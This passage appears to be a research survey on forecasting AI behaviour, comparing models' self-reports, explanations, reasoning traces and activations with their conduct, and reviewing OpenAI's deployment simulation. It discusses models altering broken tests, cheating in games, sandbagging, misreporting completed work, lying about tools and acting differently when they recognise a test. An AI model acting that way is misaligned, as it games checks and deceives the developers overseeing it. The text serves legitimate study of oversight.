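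| Behaviour | Report and behaviour, same conversation | Report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in the two conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Giving in to social pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

As with announced forecasts, asking models to predict whether they would give in to pressure changed how they behaved. With the questionnaire still in the conversation, models tended to act as they had said they would. Without it, their behaviour was no longer related to their answers. For one large Qwen model, behaviour with and without the questionnaire had a correlation of −0.96, so the settings under which it gave in most with the questionnaire were those under which it gave in least without it. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore recommend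 asking the question and testing the behaviour in separate conversations, which is also closer to how a developer would use the answers.

Implicit bias showed a different kind of mismatch, a negative correlation. Models that stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias made more stereotyped associations, whether or not they could see their earlier answers. An outsider who knew this could predict a model's behavior fairly well by expecting the opposite of its stated intention.

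When the researchers pooled the tasks, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across conversations. Giving the models 30 different personas made their self-reports more consistent across conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But it didn't make any model's behaviour match its reports, and the correlation for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Telling an agent to be a careful engineer may therefore make it describe itself as careful more consistently without making its work more careful.

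These correlations measure consistency, since none of them involves an outside predictor. The same is true of *AgentHabit* (2026), in which models chose the option that best described how they typically behave on everyday tasks, for example when they can't satisfy all of a user's constraints. Across 23 such questions, the option they chose matched their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random guessing. Someone who had used a few AI assistants could probably beat random guessing too.

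In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), two kinds of outside observers, people and a judge model, rated the models' answers, and their ratings correlated at 0.51. The models' self-reports barely correlated with the people's ratings. Even self-reported wordiness had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model produced. This isn't a fair test of privileged access, because the observers had read the answers and so had information the models lacked when they filled in the questionnaire. It does suggest that a developer will learn more from reading a sample of a model's output than from asking the model to describe itself.

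*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared models' agreement with individual statements to their choices in matching situations, and found that the two were inconsistently related within models as well. For several traits, the more strongly a model agreed with a statement, the less it generally showed the corresponding behaviour.

Some of the gap comes from how researchers ask their questions. Many studies force a choice between two options, so an indifferent model has to pick one anyway. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), letting models give neutral answers to general questions substantially raised the correlation between their stated preferences and their forced choices in concrete situations. When models could also stay neutral in the concrete situations, many consistently answered "Depends" or "Equal Preference", and the correlation fell to around zero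 or below.

Preferences that most models share are also a poor test of self-knowledge. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models from ten companies had to carry out the tasks they chose, which makes their choices stronger evidence of preference than statements alone. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among occupational tasks. One model could therefore predict another's choices fairly well by reporting its own, as with the near-twin models discussed earlier.

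### Promises not to misbehave

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) asked models how committed they were to following their rules, then pressured them to break those rules. In every run, the model claimed strong or absolute commitment. Afterwards, Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and GLM in 6.2%.

The promises were therefore right about 94–97% of the time, the same accuracy as always guessing the most common answer. Every model made the same promise in every run, so the promises couldn't help predict which model was most likely to break the rules or in which runs. The paper suggests that asking about a specific scenario might produce more varied answers.

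A more informative design would ask about many situations and include some where the model behaves badly and some where it doesn't. *Signal detection theory*, a method from psychology, can then separate a model's ability to tell the two apart from its general readiness to give one answer. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) applies it to predictions about refusing harmful requests. The standard measure of sensitivity is

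d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of requests that the model refuses and had said it would refuse, F is the share of requests that it answers but had said it would refuse, and z converts each share into a position on the bell curve. Suppose H is 95% and F is 60%. Then d′ is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. A second model with H at 60% and F at 13% has almost the same d′, at 1.38. The two are equally good at telling the requests apart, but the first is much readier to claim that it would refuse.

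*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) sets out a protocol for comparing what an agent says about taking shortcuts with how often it cheats. The protocol covers cases like the broken test, using impossible coding tasks like those described earlier. The paper hypothesizes that stated willingness will be only weakly related to the cheating rate. This is plausible because GPT-5's cheating rate differed greatly between loose and strict instructions, and a single statement of willingness can't match both rates.

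A model may also condemn an act and then commit it. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures this *judgment–action gap* by first asking a model, as an observer, what would be right in a scenario. It then makes the model the agent in a matching scenario and records what it does. The model's answer as an observer isn't a self-prediction, since someone can know that an act is wrong and correctly expect to do it anyway. Developers who treat a model's moral views as predictions of what it will do will miss cases where it does what it condemned.

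Models' statements about misconduct can still be somewhat informative. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models hypothetical questions about harm, honesty and human instructions. Models that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned described themselves that way, and their descriptions changed after further training realigned them. Such a change could alert a developer to a problem in training, even if it didn't reliably show how often a model would commit any particular act.

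These studies compare what a model says with how it behaves or how it was trained, which again measures consistency. Binder and colleagues did give an outsider the same training as the model when they tested predictions of whether the model would abandon its answer under pressure, and the outsider predicted at least as well as the model itself. Developers can also observe a model's conduct without asking it for a prediction. Anthropic, for example, runs models through simulated deployments that it writes around scenarios where an agent's failure could plausibly do harm. If developers first asked each model for a forecast in a separate conversation, and asked another model the same question, they would learn whether either forecast adds anything.

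### Why words and deeds differ

*Edge Cases in AI Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports large differences between how models said they would behave and how models had behaved in other studies. It suggests that the models either misrepresent their preferences or don't understand their own behaviour. Other possible explanations are that the question leaves out something that affects the real choice, or that training has taught the model to give approved answers whether or not they are true.

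These four causes should produce different patterns of answers when the developer varies the question. Suppose an agent alters a certain kind of broken test in 40% of runs but, when asked, gives the probability as 5%. The table shows how it might answer under each cause, in the idealised case where that is the only cause.

| Cause of the gap | Question describes the full situation | Question is about another, similar agent | Agent believes nothing depends on its answer |
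|---|---|---|---|
| No self-knowledge | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Incomplete description | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| Training to give approved answers | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Deliberate misreporting | 5% | 5% or 40% | 40% |

An incomplete description of the situation is the easiest cause of a wrong forecast to test. The developer can give the agent everything it would see in the real session up to the moment of choice, including the instructions, files and error messages. A more accurate forecast would then show that the earlier question had left out relevant information. In a long task, the developer may be unable to supply all of this, because the agent's own earlier steps produce much of what it later sees.

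If the full description doesn't improve the agent's predictions, signal detection can help distinguish a lack of self-knowledge from training to give approved answers. An agent with no self-knowledge would have a d′ near zero, since its answers would be unrelated to what it later does. An agent that has learned to sound well-behaved might deny that it would alter any test but give somewhat higher probabilities for the tests it does alter. A developer who knew the usual size of the understatement could correct for it. The uniform promises of commitment fit the second explanation but don't rule out the first, because we can't tell from identical answers whether the model knows more.

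Some errors make an agent look worse than it is. The agents in *AgentTime* said they would take longer than they did, which training to give flattering answers would hardly explain. Poor self-knowledge seems a more likely cause, and the vision-language study suggests the same cause for errors in forecasts of success.

An agent can deliberately misreport its future behavior only if it can predict that behavior at least roughly. Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict accurately which questions it can answer, and an overconfident model would score well below its target. This requirement gives some protection when an agent has to estimate its own skill, but less when it only has to conceal a simple policy, such as altering any test it can't pass.

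An agent that knowingly breaks a rule wasn't necessarily lying when it promised to follow it. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models sometimes acknowledged the rules of a game in their reasoning text just before breaking them, and a model that had cheated once in a run almost always cheated again. Those models knew what they were doing at the time, but an agent may honestly promise to report a broken test and decide to alter it only after an hour of failed attempts.

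The clearest sign of deliberate misreporting would be an answer that changes with what the agent stands to gain. The developer could ask the same question in two conversations, one where the answer appears to decide whether the agent will be released and one where it appears to have no consequences. An agent that merely repeats an approved answer should give the same answer in both. The test works only if the agent believes what it reads about the consequences, and an agent that suspects it is being tested may give the safe answer each time.

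## Outside predictions from explanations, reasoning traces and internal states

A developer who doesn't trust an agent's forecasts about itself can still study the agent's explanation of each choice, the reasoning text that came before the choice, and the activations that produced both texts. All of these may help an outsider predict what the agent will do next.

### Explanations as a guide to the next answer

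Suppose an agent reports a broken test instead of fixing it, and explains that its instructions told it not to edit tests. If that was the real reason, a reader should expect the agent to behave differently in a project without that instruction. An explanation has *counterfactual simulatability* if it helps readers predict the agent's answers to related questions in this way.

In a 2024 paper, Chen and colleagues applied this idea to language models by measuring how accurately readers predicted a model's answers after seeing its explanations. A high score may only mean that the answers were easy to guess. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem with the normalized simulatability gain, the share of a predictor's errors that an explanation removes.

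The researchers tested 18 models on seven kinds of two-way decision. Three were medical: whether a patient has heart disease, has diabetes, or will have a recurrence of breast cancer. The others were whether an employee will quit, whether a person earns more than $50,000, whether a bank customer will open a deposit account, and whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Each kind had 1,000 pairs of cases. Except in the crash dilemmas, the cases in a pair differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. Five models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results.

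Explanations made predictions more accurate for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% of the possible gain. The table gives some of the results. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Target model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Share of possible gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
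| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Within the Qwen 3 family, larger models gave more useful explanations, but the commercial models showed no clear trend. Training may matter more than size. In the Olmo 3 models, explanations became more useful during the stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

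Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the predictors. When the target gave the same answer to both cases, predictors without an explanation wrongly expected a change 17% to 39% of the time. Explanations cut this to between 12% and 20%. The two strongest predictors had the least bias to correct, and explanations improved their accuracy by only about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4% of the time without explanations, although on a smaller sample of pairs, while Gemma 3 27B was right 79.5% of the time with them. A developer may gain as much from using a better predictor as from reading the target's explanations.

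The target's randomness accounts for some of the remaining errors, but not most of them. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly to estimate the highest accuracy a predictor could reach. A predictor with that accuracy would achieve 77.8% of the possible gain for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Predictors given the explanations achieved less than half of that for both models.

Explanations also became less useful as the two cases grew less alike, which limits how far a developer can generalise from one explanation. The model's stated confidence is a partial guide to how much an explanation will help. Across all the models, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points when the target reported high confidence, 10.2 when medium and 4.5 when low, even though the targets' answers were no more accurate when they reported high confidence. Explanations helped more at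 high than at medium confidence for every commercial model, but not for all the smaller open ones.

### The trolley case

One of the crash dilemmas shows how an explanation can mislead. If the car stays on course it kills four men, and if it swerves it kills four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course. It explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

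| | Staying on course kills | Swerving kills | Stated rule (don't intervene) | Alternative rule (spare the women) | GPT-5.2's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | Four men | Four women | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Second case | Four women | Four men | Stay | Swerve | Swerve |

After the first case, both rules fit what GPT-5.2 had done. A reader who believed the explanation would adopt the stated rule and mispredict the second choice.

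Two answers aren't enough to establish that GPT-5.2 was following the alternative rule, because the researchers ran each question only once and a model with no preference between the options might pick either. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance a less likely explanation. In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2 stated that its choice was arbitrary. That may have been accurate, but it didn't help predictors, so it earns no credit under the measure.

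Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, which happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. If each predictor were wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, all five would be wrong in only 0.03% of cases. So the predictors must be making many of the same mistakes. But the explanation needn't be the cause, since all five might have been wrong in some cases without it, and in others the target may have given an unlikely answer by chance.

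Most misleading explanations don't fit the pattern of the trolley case, which looks like a model concealing a social bias. In the income task, they were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age. In the breast cancer task, they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble explaining how they use features that matter to the task. There were exceptions. In one income case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 left race and marital status out of its explanation, but changed its answer when those details changed.

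Explanations helped least with the crash dilemmas, where they gave 6.0% of the possible gain, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For every Gemma 3 model, explanations of these dilemmas made predictions worse. Explanations may also help little with the broken test, because an agent's choice there is partly moral too. An agent that has cheated may also have a motive to hide its reasons, and none of the seven tasks gave the models an obvious motive to do that.

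### Does it matter who writes the explanation?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer to the first case. They used the three best models from each family.

| Target's family | Gain from the target's own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations | Second figure as a share of the first |
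|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The target's own explanations were more useful than other models' explanations in every family, even when the other models were stronger, but the difference was small. Predictors were right about 72% of the time without explanations, so the largest difference in the table, 4.3% of the possible gain, is worth only about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. About nine-tenths of the benefit came from content that an unrelated model could also have written.

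Reasoning text may account for part of the advantage, but it can't account for all of it. A model that reasons before answering can draw on that reasoning when it writes its explanation, while the other models never see it. But the Gemma 3 models don't produce reasoning text, and their own explanations were still slightly better. Mayne and colleagues also swapped explanations between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at different reasoning settings. With reasoning turned off, Claude's own explanations were ahead by 3.4 percentage points of gain and GPT-5.2's by 8.9. With reasoning set to high, the leads were 6.4 and 5.7 points, so reasoning text may have added to Claude's advantage.

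For the Qwen 3 models, the explanations helped predictors more than the full reasoning text, which was over five times as long. The relevant facts may be easier to find in an explanation.

Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because each of the other models was explaining its own answer and had no record of how the target behaves. In one pair of cases, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the first employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed how recently she had joined, while Claude cited a mix of low salary, junior position, age and education. The two models disagreed about the second employee, who had more education and had been with the company longer. All five predictors got GPT-5.2's answer about her right using GPT-5.2's explanation and wrong using Claude's, though Claude's explanation may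 have described its own decision well.

An equally informed outsider would have seen many of the target's earlier decisions before writing about this one. It might have noticed, for example, that GPT-5.2 gives a lot of weight to how long people have been in a job. Without a comparison with such an outsider, the experiment shows that models have different reasons and that their explanations partly reflect those reasons. This is useful to a predictor, but it doesn't require knowledge that only the target could have.

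### Forecasters trained on reasoning traces

Reasoning text might contain useful information that readers miss. Levy and colleagues trained models they call Behavior Forecasters to find it. A forecaster reads the prompt, reasoning and answer from a single run of the target model. It then predicts either the chance that another run would give the same answer (rerun consistency) or how much each part of the prompt mattered to the answer.

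To measure the importance of a part, the researchers ran the target ten times on the full prompt and ten times with that part removed. If c is the share of full runs that gave the answer and c′ is the share without the part, the part's importance is

(c − c′) / c

with negative values counted as zero. If the answer appears in nine of ten full runs but only three of ten after the researchers delete a sentence, that sentence has an importance of (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9 = 0.67. All this rerunning is needed only to create training examples. Afterwards, the forecaster makes its prediction in a single pass, using less than one ten-thousandth of the computation that a leading commercial model needs to read the same run.

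The forecaster starts as a copy of the target, and the researchers then train the whole model on these examples. For the second task, they repeat the prompt after the answer. A language model can use only the preceding text when it processes each word, so without the repetition the forecaster would have to score each part of the prompt before it had read the reasoning or the answer.

The main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, and the questions came from collections of logic puzzles, factual claims and mathematical word problems. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 read the same runs and predicted the same quantities without training for the task. The scores are rank correlations, which compare the order of the predictions with the order of the true values.

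| Target and prediction | Trained forecaster | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo: importance of each part | 0.731 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| OLMo: rerun consistency | 0.571 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3.5-2B: importance of each part | 0.653 | 0.417 | 0.522 |
| Qwen3.5-2B: rerun consistency | 0.740 | 0.224 | 0.267 |

The forecaster did better on every row, but its lead on the first was small and uneven across the three collections. For OLMo's rerun consistency on factual claims, Claude scored slightly higher than the forecaster, 0.607 to 0.580. On logic puzzles, the forecaster scored 0.627 and Claude 0.069. Neither did well on word problems.

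OLMo was much worse at forecasting from its own runs. It scored 0.226 on the importance of each part and 0.159 on rerun consistency when asked for a forecast in the original conversation, and 0.167 and −0.025 when shown the run in a new conversation. OLMo is far smaller than GPT-5.4 and Claude, so general ability may explain why it did worse than they did. But the forecaster started from the same weights as OLMo, so those weights could support a good prediction after training, even though OLMo couldn't make one when asked.

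### Can a reader trust the reasoning as prose?

Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning text contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading doesn't reveal. They recommend treating the text as data from which to learn patterns. They removed parts of the forecaster's input or changed how they trained it to find out where its skill came from.

| Version of the forecaster for OLMo | Importance of each part | Rerun consistency |
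|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.723 | 0.568 |
| No reasoning text | 0.714 | 0.316 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Random starting weights instead of OLMo's | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| OLMo's weights fixed, with training only for the added output layers | 0.245 | 0.475 |

Levy and colleagues write that removing the reasoning text makes both predictions substantially worse, but their figures show this only for rerun consistency. The forecaster predicted the importance of each part almost as well without the reasoning text. It seems to have learned from the training examples which kinds of statement OLMo relies on for a given answer. The results for this task therefore provide little evidence about whether the reasoning text hides anything.

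Rerun consistency is better evidence for their view, since the forecaster's score fell from 0.568 to 0.316 without the reasoning. But besides reading the text differently, the forecaster had the advantage of training on thousands of OLMo's runs, while GPT-5.4 and Claude had seen none. Even the version that read only the prompt scored 0.348, higher than either commercial model scored with the full run. Some of that score may come from having learned which of the three collections has the most stable answers, because the scores pool all three.

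The version with random starting weights had never learned any language before this training, so it can hardly have followed OLMo's arguments. It still predicted rerun consistency better than GPT-5.4 or Claude, so it must have found simpler patterns. One may be the length of the reasoning, since a model may write more when it keeps changing its answer. A person could use a pattern like that too, once someone had pointed it out.

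Researchers could separate these explanations by giving GPT-5.4 a set of OLMo's runs, with their measured consistency, before asking for predictions. They could also train a forecaster that starts from the weights of another company's model. Levy and colleagues compared OLMo's weights only with random ones, so their results show the benefit of starting from a model already trained on language, but not whether starting from the target itself adds to it.

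In one test, reading the reasoning text as ordinary prose worked well. The researchers added a hint to each prompt and asked for the probability that the target would have answered differently without it. Claude scored 0.768, better than a forecaster trained directly on this task (0.732) and nearly as well as one that had first learned to judge the importance of parts of the text (0.800). How much a reader can learn from reasoning text depends on the question, and a developer can measure this by checking the reader's predictions against a sample of reruns.

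Forecasters also have to learn each new kind of question. When a forecaster trained on factual claims and word problems predicted rerun consistency on logic puzzles, its correlation was 0.005. After up to 600 steps of further training on the puzzles, it reached 0.438. A forecaster trained to predict how consistently an agent solves puzzles probably wouldn't help predict what the agent does with a broken test, unless the developer also trained the forecaster on runs with broken tests.

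### Signs of error in a model's activations

Some predictors use a model's activations instead of its text. A *probe* is a small statistical model that researchers train to infer something from another model's activations. Levy and colleagues cite earlier probes that predict whether a model will refuse a request, and others that detect a model's eventual answer well before it appears in the reasoning text.

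Many probes look at a single point, such as the last word of the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, describe Gnosis, a larger probe that covers the whole run. One part reads the activations from the target's final layer at every word, and another reads the target's attention patterns. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size and combines them into a probability that the answer is correct. It has about five million parameters and leaves the target unchanged.

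The researchers trained Gnosis on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, using each target's own answers and an automatic check of whether they were right. They compared it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read the answers as an outside judge. Each result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5.

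| Target model | Predictor | Competition maths | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gnosis | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Gnosis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Gnosis did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro for the small Qwen model in all three subjects, but for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b it did better only on trivia. Gemini can work out many of the answers, whereas Gnosis gets all its information about the subject from the target's activations, so a more capable judge than Gemini might change the comparison. Gnosis also did better than a probe that read only the last word of the answer, scoring 0.95 to the probe's 0.86 on mathematics for a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters.

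Gnosis can also assess unfinished answers, so it can be used to predict failures as well as detect them. Given only the first 40% of an answer, it was nearly as accurate as it was with the full text, although it was trained only on complete answers. A developer could use it to stop a run that is likely to fail, or to pass the question to a stronger model. It takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length.

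In practice, Gnosis is an outside predictor with access to the target's activations. Ghasemabadi and Niu describe this as a model's awareness of its own failures, but the target never reports anything, and Gnosis's success doesn't show that the target could state the same probability if asked.

Some of the useful information is not specific to the target model. A version of Gnosis trained on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model also judged answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. It scored 0.93 on mathematics, nearly as high as the 0.96 for a version trained on the larger model itself. The two models' activations differ in size, so the smaller model presumably had to process the larger one's text while Gnosis read the smaller model's activations. The researchers found that this works less well between models with different writing styles.

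Predicting whether an answer is correct is also different from predicting whether it is honest. If a developer trains a probe on coding runs and counts a run as correct when every test passes, a run in which the agent altered a broken test to make it pass will count as correct. The probe would learn to predict whether the tests pass, regardless of how the agent got them to pass. To predict tampering, the developer would need runs that someone had checked for it.

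### Whose activations predict a model's mistakes?

If a model has private information about whether it knows an answer, a probe trained on its activations should predict its mistakes better than one trained on another model's. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with three models of similar size: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They gave each question to all three and recorded the activations at the question's last word, before the model answered. They then trained a separate probe on each model's activations to predict whether one of the three models, the target, would answer correctly.

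On the full sets of questions, the target's own activations gave little or no advantage. Gemma was the exception on factual questions, but its activations were also the best outside source for predicting the other two models. This suggests that Gemma's activations represent questions better in general, rather than containing more information about Gemma itself. In mathematics, predictions from an embedding model, which converts text into numbers and doesn't answer questions, were equally good.

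Ashuach and colleagues suspected that these averages were misleading because the models were often both right or both wrong, agreeing on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. When two models usually succeed on the same questions, a probe can predict the target's success from signs that the other model knows the answer. The researchers therefore retested the same probes on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong, which is the test needed to address the similarity objection to self-prediction.

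On those questions, the target's own activations gave slightly better predictions for all three models and all three sets of factual questions. When the researchers added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another possible outside source, the AUC for the target's own activations was 0.015 to 0.034 higher, averaged over the layers they tested. Seven of the nine differences remained statistically significant. The target's own activations still had no advantage in mathematics.

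The predictions were also poor. The reported differences imply that, on the factual questions where models disagreed, probes on the target's own activations had AUCs of only about 0.50 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Even at each model's best layer, the AUCs were below 0.6. On this evidence, the private information exists, but a developer could do little with it on the questions where no other source would help.

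Even this lead may be too large. The outside probe has learned that when its own source model seems to know the answer, the target probably does too. This shortcut works on most questions, but the researchers kept only the questions where it fails. On those questions, it misleads the outside probe, and several of the implied outside scores are slightly below 0.5. The models still differ in what their activations reveal about their own success, but part of the lead comes from testing the outside probe on questions where its shortcut fails.

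The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think it comes from memory. Whether a model can recall a fact depends on its training, and signs of successful recall build up as the model processes the question. The difficulty of a mathematical problem depends more on the problem itself, which is available to every model. Even for facts, much of the information the probes used was available outside the model. When the researchers stripped the questions down to names and nouns, the probes kept much of their accuracy, probably because models tend to recall more facts about familiar subjects.

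## Developers' forecasts of behaviour after release

Probes and explanations help predict single answers, but before releasing a model, a developer also needs to know how often it will misbehave across millions of conversations. *Deployment simulation* estimates this rate by having the new model respond in conversations recorded from an earlier model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested the method on the company's GPT-5 series.

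### Replaying recorded conversations

The forecast for GPT-5.4 took five steps:

1. The researchers drew a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, GPT-5.2, and cut off each one after a message from the user.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply.
3. An automated audit searched these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour to add to the researchers' list.
4. Another model graded each reply for every kind of misbehaviour on the list. The share of replies it flagged became the predicted rate, and the researchers froze the predictions and the grading instructions.
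5. After the release, the same grader measured how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved with real users.

With this method, nobody has to guess which situations will cause trouble. If one in a thousand recorded conversations involves a broken test, about one in a thousand simulated conversations will too.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The list covered 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine other behaviours, such as misstating a tool's output. The researchers left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Their main results therefore provide little evidence about how an agent will handle a broken test in a customer's project.

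OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calls the GPT-5.4 predictions "pre-registered", although the main analysis uses the set revised after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three models), predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

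By both measures, the simulation did about as well as a forecast that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. Using the published rates for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a log-scale correlation of about 0.88 with the outcomes, compared with about 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both. The correlations are high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others, whichever model is used.

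The researchers had registered the hypothesis that simulation would beat this no-change forecast, but the results didn't support it (p = 0.66). The table gives some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
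| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The registered test used the log-likelihood score, which gives most weight to common behaviours, so the average depends heavily on a few of them and the test can't establish which method is better. Simulation would have come out ahead if fabricated facts had been excluded, and would have lost by two and a half times as much if lying about tools had been excluded.

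Simulation did better on large changes, where forecasts are most needed. It beat the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the other nine. Before release, however, a developer knows only which rates the simulation predicts will change that much, not which ones will. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate that differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by a factor of at least 1.5 for eight behaviours, and five of those rates then moved in the predicted direction.

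Comparing a new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate, rather than its real rate, better predicts whether a behaviour will become more or less common, because errors common to both simulations cancel out. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, but its real rate was 56.0. GPT-5.4's simulated rate was 36.5, which suggests a large fall when compared with 56.0 but almost no change when compared with 37.6. The real rate rose to 63.4, so the comparison between simulations was much closer to the truth.

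The researchers also compared simulation with difficult prompts, which OpenAI selects from conversations where earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases, 13 disallowed-content rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the difficult prompts 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six failures concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score and the test could predict only a tie. Excluding extremism, simulation was correct on nine of ten changes and the difficult prompts on seven.

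For six of nine kinds of content, simulation also estimated GPT-5.4's rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did (p = 0.047). Simulation's advantage was weaker in the forecasts that the researchers registered before the release (p = 0.13).

### The largest error

*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it were searching for information. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the grader found 35.2. The forecast implied that the behaviour would almost disappear, but it became three times as common.

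A forecast can go wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because the recorded conversations differ from those the new model will have. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer its own recorded conversations in the simulator. If this rerun gives a rate R, then

observed / predicted = (observed / R) × (R / predicted)

The first factor is the error from the environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. The second is the error from the sample of conversations, since only the conversations differ. If the forecast is 20, the rerun rate is 10 and the observed rate is 20, each error is twofold, but the two cancel and the forecast appears exactly right.

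With a perfect environment, the largest error for any behaviour would have been about 2.5×. The total error for calculator hacking was 21×, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error came from running the model on different software in simulation than in ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this.

Forecasts based on conversations may not keep their smaller error. People used GPT-5.4 much as they had used GPT-5.2, but a model with new tools could attract different requests. The rate of misbehaviour also varied over time for the same model. For the typical behaviour, this variation was larger than the change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain some of it. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations.

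The audit for new misbehaviour has had one success. Run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it would have found calculator hacking before release. Calculator hacking was fairly common in that model, so this is limited evidence that the audit would catch other behaviours.

### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It ruins forecasts if the model behaves differently as a result. Suppose a coding agent alters broken tests in 40% of runs when it believes it is working for a customer, but in 5% when it believes it is in a test. If it recognises 99% of an evaluator's cases, the evaluator will measure

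0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.35%

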